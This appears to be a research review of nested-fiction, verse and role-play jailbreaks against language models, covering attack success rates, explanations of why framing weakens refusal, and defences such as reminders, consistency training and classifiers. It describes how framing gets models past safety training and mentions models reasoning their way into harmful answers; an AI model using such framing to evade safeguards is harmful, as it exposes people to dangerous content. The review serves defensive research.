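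In the larger of two experiments, a model converted 1,200 harmful requests into verse, keeping their meaning as close as possible to the original. The success rate rose from 8.08% for the original requests to 43.07% for the poems. Twenty handwritten poems had a higher success rate of 62%, but there were no matching results for plain requests. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Direct requests | The same requests in verse | Hand-written poems |
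|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |

The converted poems are good evidence that style alone can weaken refusals, because each has a plain version for comparison. The main weakness is that the three judge models were also among the 25 tested, though people checked a sample of the judgements. Some of the hand-written poems also had a narrative frame, so they test the effect of style less clearly.

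Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist poetry better because they fail to work out the request behind a metaphor. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a weak model sometimes resists deeply nested stories. Results for the GPT-5 family fit this explanation, with attack success rates of 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5% from the largest model to the smallest. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller GPT-OSS model was much more vulnerable than the larger one, at 23.3% to 8.9%.

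The verse results also give some support to the idea that reasoning helps. Kimi K2 answered 64.7% of the converted poems, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a version trained to reason first, answered 39.0%. The two versions had different training, so this is a weaker comparison than turning reasoning on and off in the same model.

Adding a story and a task seems to make a disguise more effective on some of the most resistant models. Bisconti and colleagues tested their 40 stories on the same 25 models and one more. The stories succeeded 47.5% of the time on Anthropic's three models, where the hand-written poems had averaged 30%. But the two sets contained different requests, and the stories already included some of the harmful material, so the difference can't be attributed to nesting alone.

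*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), the later study on 31 models, suggests that fiction isn't the strongest frame. It rewrote harmful requests in five ways, each pairing a text with a task such as interpreting it or analysing its plot. Success rose from 3.84% for the original requests to 55.14% for the rewritten ones. The theological debate was the most effective version, at 64.7%, and the stream-of-consciousness memoir was the least effective, at 36.8%. The version that asked for analysis of a story fell between them.

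Opus 4.6 scored 15.6% in this study, although the forum prompt never worked on it. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of request. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on weapons requests in both tests. Galisai and colleagues report 26.3% for "cyber offence", but that category consists of requests about privacy and intellectual property, whereas the forum test asked for help with hacking. They also told their judges to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, which would raise the success rate on every model.

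### Are open models more vulnerable?

Closed models seem to have resisted the poems better than open-weight models in the tests by Bisconti and colleagues, although they conclude from the hand-written poems that closed models had no systematic advantage. By the usual classification, 13 of the 25 models are closed and 12 are open-weight. The hand-written poems succeeded an average of 49% of the time against the closed models and 76% against the open ones. For the converted poems, the averages were 33% and 54%.

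But OpenAI and Anthropic account for the entire gap between open and closed models on the converted poems. Without their six closed models, the other seven averaged 57%, slightly worse than the open ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did far better than any Gemini model and nearly as well as GPT-5. The developer's approach to safety therefore seems to matter more than whether the weights are public, at least for this attack.

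OpenAI's open and closed models differed more on other attacks. On the hand-written poems, GPT-OSS-120B answered ten of twenty and GPT-5 answered two. In Galisai and colleagues' study, the rates were 55.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and 30.2% for the closed GPT-5.4. But Fang and colleagues' rebuilt attacks succeeded much less often on GPT-OSS-120B than on GPT-5.1. The models differ in more than how they are accessed, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of service-level filters.

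The forum test gives some evidence of whether filters or the models themselves stopped the attacks, because it counted empty responses, which usually mean that a filter stopped the answer. Without reasoning, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 returned empty responses to 114 of the 179 disguised requests. None of the other 65 jailbroke the model, so something else, probably the model's own training, stopped those. With reasoning turned on, the service blocked all 179 disguised requests and every direct request, so filtering alone could explain why no jailbreak succeeded.

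Meta's older open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, failed almost every time. The newer system, Muse Spark, did much better, but the comparison doesn't show whether filtering or training made the difference. Muse Spark might have refused most of the requests even without its filters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had no empty responses and no successful jailbreaks, which suggests that a model can resist this prompt without a separate filter. The services for Opus and Sonnet blocked about half of the requests, and the models refused the rest. Grok's filter blocked 30% to 41% of direct requests and none of the disguised ones, but the newer Grok models still refused nearly every request.

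Empty responses are an imperfect measure of filtering because a service can also replace a blocked answer with a short refusal that looks as if the model wrote it. Some of Haiku's apparent refusals could have come from a hidden filter. The evidence supports a contribution from both training and filtering, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how much each adds. That would require running the same model on the same requests with its filters on and off.

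People who download a model can also get around its safety training without a nested story. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can interfere directly with how the model generates its answer. The Indian Express describes a tool that removes much of a model's refusal training with very little effort. Better resistance to nested stories would still protect people who use an open model through a chatbot or another company's service, but it would do little to stop someone willing to modify the model.

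## Why nesting weakens refusal

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model that refuses a direct request sometimes answers it inside a story or task. Some of these explanations compete, while others describe the same behaviour at different levels, so evidence for one doesn't always count against another. Most of the evidence comes from role-play with a single frame or from general jailbreak prompts. Few researchers have studied a model's internals while it writes a story within a story.

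### Obedience

Li and colleagues compare the model to a participant in Milgram's experiment, who played a teacher punishing a learner's mistakes. About 65% of participants obeyed the experimenter to the end. In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the model is the teacher and the story is the learner. Li and colleagues argue that the nested layers gradually cause "self-loss", in which the model follows instructions without considering the danger of its response.

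The analogy to Milgram's obedience study doesn't explain why the direct request fails. The same user sends both prompts, so a model that deferred to the user's authority should answer both. The authority would have to come from inside the story, perhaps from a character who gives orders, but DeepInception's characters only contribute ideas toward a shared goal. Milgram tested the role of authority in a later version of his study, where an ordinary person gave the orders and obedience fell sharply. Li and colleagues ran no comparable test.

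*DeepInception* cites evidence that language models reproduce Milgram's results. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in Milgram's first experiment. But a model could accurately predict that a participant would obey without being obedient itself. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) ran the scenario on newer models and varied the participant's personality instead of the authority. DeepSeek V3 stopped at level 35.4 on average when playing a very disagreeable person and at 24.7 when playing a very agreeable one. The character a model plays can therefore affect how far it goes even if the person giving the orders stays the same.

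In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three recent reasoning models for help making regulated substances and varied the authority of the person asking. One pair of prompts described the same short scene, with a famous expert and a stranger both present, and changed only which of them asked the question. Compliance rose from 25% when the stranger asked to 35% when the expert did, over 18,000 conversations.

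The effect is real but modest, and it may not reflect obedience, because the expert had knowledge rather than the power to command. A model could reasonably take an expert's question as a sign of a legitimate purpose. In another pair of prompts, compliance rose from 23% to 45% when the person asking changed from a stranger to a close relative, who has no special authority. This shows that changing who asks can weaken refusal without adding any authority. Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depends heavily on the wording, so the results don't show that family ties work better than authority.

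The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from asking an easier related question first. This resembles Milgram's gradual escalation more closely than the scene with the expert does. The increase can also be explained without obedience, since a helpful answer to a similar question earlier in the conversation makes another helpful answer a more likely continuation.

### Conditional probability

Li and colleagues also give an argument in terms of probability. Let *X* be the direct request, *X′* the nesting prompt added to it, *H′* the story the model writes and *H* the harmful content. Then

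*p*(*H*, *H′* | *X*, *X′*) = *p*(*H* | *H′*, *X*, *X′*) × *p*(*H′* | *X*, *X′*)

The probability that the model writes both the story and the harmful content equals the probability that it writes the story multiplied by the probability that it adds the harmful content after writing the story.

This equation is true of any two pieces of text, so it can't explain why an attack works. If *H′* were a refusal, for example, the second factor might be close to 1 and the first close to 0, and the equation would still hold. The explanation depends on assuming that the first factor is large, meaning that a model that has begun the right story will probably add the harmful content. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by appealing to the Milgram experiment, so the probability argument depends on the obedience analogy and can't independently support it.

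A model could write countless stories, so any one exact story is extremely improbable. For the argument to be useful, *H′* therefore has to mean any suitable story and *H* any version of the harmful content. Suppose the chatbot with the door code agrees to write the night porter's story 90% of the time, and the porter gives the real code in 20% of those stories. The attack then succeeds 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time. If a direct request works 1% of the time, the story makes success 18 times as likely.

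There is reason to expect the story to raise the probability of harmful content even if the model is not hypnotised or submissive. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. After several paragraphs in which characters work out a plan, an abrupt refusal would be an unusual continuation.

To support their assumption, Li and colleagues measured perplexity. For a text *y* of *n* tokens that follows a text *x*, it is

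PPL(*y* | *x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>))

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues used harmful answers that Vicuna had produced under GCG as *H*, and Llama-2's responses to DeepInception, the persuasion attack PAP and a direct request as *H′*. The harmful answers were most predictable, with the lowest perplexity, after the DeepInception responses.

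The result fits the assumption, but the comparison is badly confounded. Llama-2's responses to the direct requests had an average harmfulness rating of 1.00 out of 5, which means every one was a refusal. The PAP responses averaged 1.31, so most were probably refusals too. Harmful text is harder to predict after a refusal than after a story. The DeepInception responses averaged 2.26, so some already contained harmful content, which alone would make an answer on the same subject easier to predict. A fairer test would compare a harmless nested story with a harmless text of the same length on the same subject.

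Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so a long answer can have low perplexity even if its opening was very unlikely. But a model either begins a harmful answer or refuses within the first few tokens. The test measures how well the model predicts a harmful answer that someone else supplied, which is weak evidence that it would have started one.

### Attention and priority

Ding and colleagues tried to explain why nesting weakens refusal by measuring which words of a prompt influence the model most. They used gradients, as GCG does, to score each word. Calling these scores "attention" is slightly misleading, because they are not the attention weights that the model uses to combine information from different words.

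In a direct request for help with theft, the instruction to write and the word for the crime scored highest. When Ding and colleagues reworded the request, the scores were more spread out, but the model still refused. When they also nested the reworded request in a table to fill in or a passage to continue, the words describing the task scored higher than the harmful request, and the model complied. They conclude that the model prioritized the outer task over the request inside it and, more generally, usefulness over safety.

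The published example covers five versions of one request, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common the pattern is. A nested prompt also contains many more words about the task, and some of the influence would move to them even if the request were harmless. To connect the shift with the jailbreak, researchers would have to compare successful nested prompts with similar ones that the model refused, and with harmless requests in the same frame. Even then, the maps would show only that the shift and the jailbreak occur together. To show that the shift causes the jailbreak, researchers would have to change how the model processes the words about the task and see whether it starts refusing again.

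Another of Ding and colleagues' results supports the idea of priority better than the maps do. They asked GPT-4 to classify ReNeLLM's prompts as harmful or harmless, and rejecting those it classified as harmful would have cut the attack's success by 89.4%. Yet GPT-4 often complied when it received such prompts as ordinary requests. It could evidently recognise the harm when asked about it, so it can't have failed to refuse only because the disguise hid the request. GPT-3.5's classifications would have cut the attack's success by only 17.7%, so the disguise may have hidden the intent from that model.

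### Competing aims and unfamiliar forms

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates DeepInception, offers the most influential explanation of jailbreaks. It proposes that safety training fails in two ways. In *competing objectives*, a prompt sets the model's training to continue text and follow instructions against its training to refuse. In *mismatched generalization*, a prompt takes a form that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that its safety training didn't cover.

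A nested story could weaken refusal by setting it against other things the model was trained to do. Writing fiction on request is normally harmless, so refusing conflicts with the model's training to follow instructions, and stopping halfway conflicts with its training to continue text plausibly. A story within a story may also look unlike the plain requests the model was trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested the first idea with 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. Prefix injection, which told the model to open with an enthusiastic agreement, succeeded 22% of the time. When they replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack, whose rules forbade the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded 25% of the time, and reversing the rules reduced this to zero. The first difference is only about seven successes against two, but both results are in the direction that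 competing objectives would predict. The prefix injection result also fits the conditional-probability account, since an agreeable opening changes which continuation is likely.

To exploit mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. This worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% to GPT-3.5, which usually couldn't understand them. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding without learning to refuse requests written in it. Role-play attacks did better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, which suggests that they weren't limited by the model's ability to understand the frame.

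Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 are the most relevant to story-based attacks. All the role-play attacks failed on this model, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. The paper cites evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and that training seems to have worked. But Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play prompts, so it may have learned to reject the role-play frame regardless of the request inside it. Other attacks still worked, and for every request at least one attack succeeded.

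Testing either explanation properly requires knowing what a model saw in safety training, which developers of closed models rarely publish. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect for this reason. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to validate mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists separately, but competing objectives could equally explain why a combination succeeds.

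### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Researchers can test some of these ideas more directly on open-weight models. For each token, a model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Researchers can average the hidden states for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones to get a direction. They can then add that direction to new hidden states, a method called *steering*, to test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

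In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the model's reply. Hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first of these tokens, and mainly by whether the model was going to refuse at the second.

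To check that these were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a given request could cause harm. When the request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer from "no" to "yes". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "no", apparently making the models more inclined to refuse but not to judge the request harmful. This is good evidence that a model can register a request as harmful without refusing it.

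They then tested jailbreaks. General jailbreak templates mostly lowered the refusal signal, and in many cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording could lower the harmfulness signal itself. A detector based only on that signal shows how often it survived:

| Model | Template jailbreaks still registering as harmful | Persuasive jailbreaks still registering as harmful |
|---|---|---|
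| Llama-2 | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Qwen2 reverses the pattern, so the type of disguise doesn't determine the mechanism by itself. The templates weren't specifically nested stories either.

The study closest to nested fiction is Chowdhury, Chang and Li's *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). They wrote four role-play frames, each with a persona, a professional scenario, and rules for the task and its output. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without role-play, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests. Role-play reduced them to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the frames.

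For the internal measurements, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, first without role-play (*r*) and then with it (*δ*). Their score is, in essence,

*ρ* = ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²

The numerator measures how far the new difference points in the original direction, and the denominator scales the result so that 1 means the original strength and 0 means nothing is left in that direction. The next table gives scores from the later layers of the three models for which requests that succeeded through role-play could be compared with requests that the model still refused.

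| Where they measured | Role-play removed the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Just before the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the request itself, but little of that distinction remained just before the answer began. This counts against a literal reading of "self-loss", since the model still seems to detect the danger when it reads the request. However, both studies took their measurements before the model had written anything, so the signal could still fade over a long nested story, as Li and colleagues' account predicts.

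The signal before the answer was weak even when the model refused. Role-play seems to reduce it in general, and the successful attacks reduce it further. The comparison was also flawed because the Llama and Qwen models had a system prompt only in the condition without role-play. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing prompt can't be the whole explanation.

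Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the hidden states just before the answer. Putting back the missing difference restored refusal, reaching 100% in the best settings, though they chose those settings using the same requests they tested. In a stricter test on held-out requests, they reversed the internal effects of separate parts of the frame. Without a persona, this reduced harmful answers on all four models by 11 to 72 percentage points.

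But reversing the effect of the scenario also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. The edits evidently control refusal, but they don't specifically restore the link between recognising harm and refusing.

In a frame without a persona, adding the rules to the scenario increased harmful answers by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the rules increased them by 38.4. Adding a persona to both increased them by only 12.4, but many requests were already succeeding by then, so the persona had less room to make a difference. Even so, these results fit the competing-objectives explanation better than Li and colleagues' emphasis on the model's ability to take on a character.

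A more detailed test on Llama provides some of the causal evidence that Ding and colleagues' maps lack. Chowdhury and colleagues took three attention heads, which move information between tokens, and replaced their outputs with those from the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have this effect, so the scenario acts partly through attention, at least in this model. The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguished acting out a scenario from analysing one, but the results also changed with the wording of the instruction to analyse, so it's unclear what information the heads carry.

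### When writing the story is the right response

A model may be behaving acceptably when it agrees to write a story about criminals. Novels and films often depict crime without normally teaching people how to commit it. On this view, the model fails only when the story includes detail that someone could use. Many apparent jailbreaks would then be acceptable, including most stories that a keyword judge counts as jailbreaks but that give no specific, convincing answer.

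Models may already be too cautious with fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well they could play characters ranging from moral to villainous and found that their portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. They struggled most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The paper recommends training models to distinguish between producing harmful content and portraying a villain. Making models refuse more stories would probably worsen their legitimate fiction.

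This view also changes how to interpret the internal measurements. A model should be less inclined to refuse when the user wants a story, and it could start writing and still leave out the dangerous steps. Measurements taken before the first word can't show whether it will. But this view doesn't explain all the results. Chowdhury and colleagues counted harmful answers separately from failures to refuse, and the harmful answers also increased, so the models were often giving the harmful content as well as accepting the role.

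### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment that separated these explanations would need an open-weight model whose safety training the researchers controlled. They could start with several hundred requests whose answers are easy to check, each with a harmless counterpart, and place them in nested stories. They would then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Explanation that predicts a large effect |
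|---|---|
| An instruction in the story comes from a commander or from an equal | Obedience |
| The reply starts with a harmless nested story or an equally long factual text | Conditional probability |
| Selected attention heads receive their outputs from the direct request | Attention to the surrounding task |
| The prompt makes completing the story optional or compulsory | Competing objectives |
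| Safety training includes other nested stories or only plain requests | Mismatched generalization |

The experiment would also need controls that earlier tests lacked, including a way to vary nesting depth without changing length and a direct-request baseline with the same response budget.

Several of the changes could matter at once. Competing objectives and conditional probability are especially hard to separate, because an instruction to finish the story also changes which continuation is likely. The training comparison would be the most informative. One copy of the model would be trained to refuse only plain harmful requests. A second would also be trained to refuse harmful requests inside stories and answer harmless ones inside similar stories. If the second copy refused harmful requests in new kinds of story and still answered the harmless ones, gaps in safety training would be enough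 to explain much of the problem. If it refused both, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play, it would have learned only to refuse requests inside stories, whether or not they were harmful.

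## Experiments with defences and their cost

A defence against nested-context attacks can change the prompt, train the model further, or check the response before the user sees it. It can fail by letting harmful answers through or by making the system refuse harmless requests (*over-refusal*). A low attack success rate is stronger evidence that a defence works if the attacker was *adaptive*, meaning able to revise the attack in response to the defence. Many of the tests below used the same prompts with and without a defence.

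### Reminders and examples in the prompt

The simplest defences only add text to the prompt. A *self-reminder* tells the model to respond responsibly, and *in-context defence* adds examples in which a model refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues tried both against DeepInception. The table gives harmfulness scores assigned by GPT-4, on the scale where a model that refuses every request scores 20%.

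| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 69.6% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Vicuna | 71.2% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama-2 | 42.8% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

The self-reminder stopped the attack almost completely on three of the six models, although Li and colleagues conclude that it generally fails to protect them. GPT-4's score of 21.6% is only four rating points above the total for 50 refusals, and GPT-4o's 20.8% is two points above it. The reminder clearly failed on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. GPT-3.5's scores rose slightly under both defences, but the increases are within the margin of error.

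A reminder may work only if the model has already learned to refuse and needs a cue to do so. That would explain why reminders did little for Vicuna, which had less safety training than Llama-2 or GPT-4, but not why they did little for GPT-3.5, which also had safety training.

Mia and colleagues tested the same two defences on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. DeepInception succeeded on 42% of 50 requests with no defence, 16% with in-context defence and 8% with a self-reminder. Both tests used the fixed DeepInception template, so neither shows what would happen if an attacker rewrote the story to get past the added text.

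Ding and colleagues suspected that nesting makes a model put usefulness ahead of safety, so they tried adding instructions that told models which should come first. The table shows how often ReNeLLM's prompts succeeded with each instruction.

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be useful | 95.9% | 74.7% | 97.8% | 50.3% | 77.4% |
| Be safe and useful | 94.8% | 48.4% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 54.9% |
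| Put safety first | 82.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Put safety first, with an example of how to check a request | 13.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Put safety first and check the request | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stating the priority was enough for every model except GPT-3.5, which also had to be told to examine the request. This supports the idea that these models could often recognise the harm but didn't act on it.

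The first row is the right baseline for the others. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 368 prompts, the number Ding and colleagues used in another defence test after selecting prompts that had worked on every model. If this was the same set, about half the prompts failed on Claude-2 when rerun, even without a safety instruction. Prompts selected for their success tend to do worse when repeated, because some of the original successes were due to chance.

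ReNeLLM's search can adapt, but in these tests Ding and colleagues reused prompts from before they added the defences. They also tested only attacks, so their results don't show whether the defences made the models refuse more harmless requests.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, measured how often models refuse harmless requests under a similar method called goal prioritisation. They used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. On DeepSeek-V3, the instruction cut the success rate of a set of ready-made PAIR prompts from 82.4% to 15.7%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.2% to 18.8%. Both changes were smaller on GPT-4.1, where the attack success rate fell from 68.7% to 27.8% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 9.2%. The PAIR prompts came from an attack on a different model,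 so they weren't adaptive either.

### Checking the prompt before answering

Other defences try to detect an attack before the model answers. Ding and colleagues tested two of them on the 368 prompts. A perplexity filter stopped only 4.1%, as expected, because the attack is disguised as a readable task. RA-LLM makes several copies of the prompt, deletes random parts of each, and rejects the original if enough of the copies are refused. It stopped 28% with Llama-2 as the checking model and 24% with Claude-2.

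Rejecting prompts that GPT-4 classified as harmful worked much better. It would have blocked most of ReNeLLM's successful attacks and at least 99% of those from GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Ding and colleagues point out that running a second large model on every request is slow and expensive. None of these checks was tested against an attack search that could adapt to it.

### Training on disguised requests

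Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on data to which they had added harmful requests hidden in code-completion tasks. Afterwards, the success rate of ReNeLLM's table-filling task fell from 100% to zero, but its text-continuation task still succeeded 88.1% of the time. They attribute the difference to the similarity between filling in a table and completing code. The refusals extended to a similar task but hardly at all to an unfinished story, as mismatched generalization would predict.

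Cao and colleagues used a much wider range of training examples and a different procedure, Answer-Then-Check. The model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, compares the summary with a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. In the door-code example, the chatbot might not detect a problem in a request for a story about a porter, but the problem would be obvious in a summary where the porter says "heron".

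The training set had 80,426 examples, including harmful requests disguised in several ways, but no DeepInception or ReNeLLM prompts. The next table shows how often those two attacks succeeded on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, according to HarmBench's classifier. The second column of figures is for ordinary training on WildJailbreak, a large collection of plain and disguised requests that also supplied much of Cao and colleagues' data.

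| Model and attack | No added training | WildJailbreak training | Answer-Then-Check | Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepInception | 22.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM | 24.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepInception | 28.8% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 73.8% | 24.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Ordinary training was almost enough to defend against DeepInception. Although the template was new to these models, they had probably encountered stories and role-play in training, since Cao and colleagues describe one of the attacks in their training set as using personas and role-play. ReNeLLM was harder to defend against, perhaps because its routine tasks looked less like the training examples.

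ReNeLLM was also adaptive here, because its search used the target model's replies, but DeepInception was not. PAIR, another adaptive attack, did better against the version of Answer-Then-Check without reinforcement learning. On Llama, it still succeeded on 9.9% of requests by HarmBench's classifier and 30.4% by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for safe summaries as well as safe answers, reduced those figures to 0.3% and 3.2%. Llama Guard supplied the safety reward, so HarmBench's classifier is the more independent measure of that version.

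This training made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. Llama refused 6.4% of XSTest before training, 2.8% after the basic version and 0.8% after reinforcement learning. This is probably because more than half the training examples were harmless, including 29,072 in the style of a jailbreak, which made the models less likely to refuse a request just because it had an elaborate frame.

The reinforcement-learning version also lowered Llama's average score on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge from about 62% to 58%. The basic version of the trained Qwen model took a third longer on mathematics problems, though a variant that skips the check on ordinary requests removed most of the delay. The summary can also contain the harmful answer. A company can hide the summary from users of a closed service, but anyone running an open-weight model can read it. Cao and colleagues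 report that reinforcement learning made the summaries much safer.

### Training a model to ignore the frame

Another approach teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the direct one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of the same model. The student sees the disguised request *x̃* and writes a response. The teacher, which never changes, sees only the direct request *x* and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The difference for token *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is

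*δ*<sub>*t*</sub> = log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x̃*) − log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x*)

where *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> stands for the tokens already written. Training reduces this difference. If the student starts a story about the night porter, the teacher, which has seen only a demand for the door code, finds that opening very unlikely. The student therefore becomes less likely to start the story and more likely to refuse. An older form of consistency training has the teacher write its responses in advance, and the student learns to copy them.

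Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and PAIR-generated versions of them, which often used role-play, then tested the models on 100 other requests. With fixed attack prompts, training reduced the attack success rate from 32–38% to at most 1%. An older method did nearly as well.

They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever it got a harmful answer. This is a much harder test than replaying old prompts. The attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of new requests to the undefended models, but on about 1% or fewer after the new training.

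The paper gives inconsistent figures for the older method. The abstract says it stopped 87% of the adaptive attacks, but the introduction says the attacker succeeded 87% of the time, and the results section gives an average success rate of 5%. The figures for the new method are consistent throughout, but the size of its improvement over the older one is uncertain. The older method also reduced the accuracy of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, to below 10% on three general tests.

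These results show that training can protect a model against an attacker who adapts, at least when the attacker has a 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed amount of training. They don't cover stories with several layers, and the attacker might have done better with more time.

Training a model to reason does not replace training it to reason about safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that were trained to reason on harmless tasks and then used their reasoning to justify answering plainly harmful requests. In many cases, the models assumed that the request was for fiction, though the user had not said so.

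### Filters on the response

A filter that reads only the response is not directly exposed to the attack prompt. Li and colleagues ran DeepInception responses through two such filters. OpenAI's content detector rated 100% of GPT-4's responses and 94.0% of GPT-3.5's as safe. The original LlamaGuard rated 96.9% of GPT-4's and 88.5% of GPT-3.5's as safe.

Many of those responses contained little harm to detect, since GPT-4's average harmfulness score in this test was 45.5%, about a third of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on just the responses with the highest harmfulness rating. Both detectors passed all of GPT-4's and 90% of GPT-3.5's, which would be consistent with a sample as small as ten.

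Li and colleagues conclude that harmful content from DeepInception can get past output filters. In this interpretation, the filters detect text that resembles instructions or threats but not the same information when fictional characters discuss it. But the judge that gave those responses the top rating was also a model, and it may have scored dramatic scenes as useful answers. This second interpretation fits the human ratings, which put GPT-4's responses at only 11.2% of the maximum. Both could be partly true, and the safe rates don't distinguish between them. To do that, people would have to read the top-rated responses without knowing how either model had scored them.

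The same doubt applies to ReNeLLM. OpenAI's detector flagged none of the 368 successful attacks in Ding and colleagues' test, but the GPT-4 evaluation that counted them as successful did not require a useful answer. Ding and colleagues attribute this result to the detector's narrow list of prohibited subjects and weak underlying model.

*GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a newer safety classifier and includes an error analysis with evidence for both readings. Several of the harmful prompts it missed were long fictional narratives or role-play personas, and the length of the story seemed to dilute the signs of harm. But a substantial share of the apparent misses had debatable labels, and "safe" was a reasonable classification for them. The misses were prompts rather than responses, so the comparison with Li and colleagues' test is indirect.

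A later version of Llama Guard caught most harmful stories in Cao and colleagues' experiments. HarmBench's classifier counted 70 successful DeepInception responses out of 313 from Llama-3.1-8B without the filter and 9 with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number fell from 90 to 7. The same filter did much worse against the ready-made PAIR prompts, whose success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 37.4% to 29.1%. The DeepInception template was again fixed, so these results don't show how well the filter would work against a story written to avoid it.

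Anthropic has put more effort into testing its filters against people who adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that checks both the model's inputs and its outputs. On a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. Larger classifiers, more training data and additional ways of rewriting the training examples improved the results. The paper's subtitle refers to thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break a system and can change tactics when an attempt fails.

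The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), added probes, which check the model's internal states for signs of harm, and classifiers that read the request and response together. Reading both should help with nested fiction, because a line of dialogue may look harmless when read without the user's request. Paid testers, the British and American government AI institutes, and FAR.AI all attacked the system.

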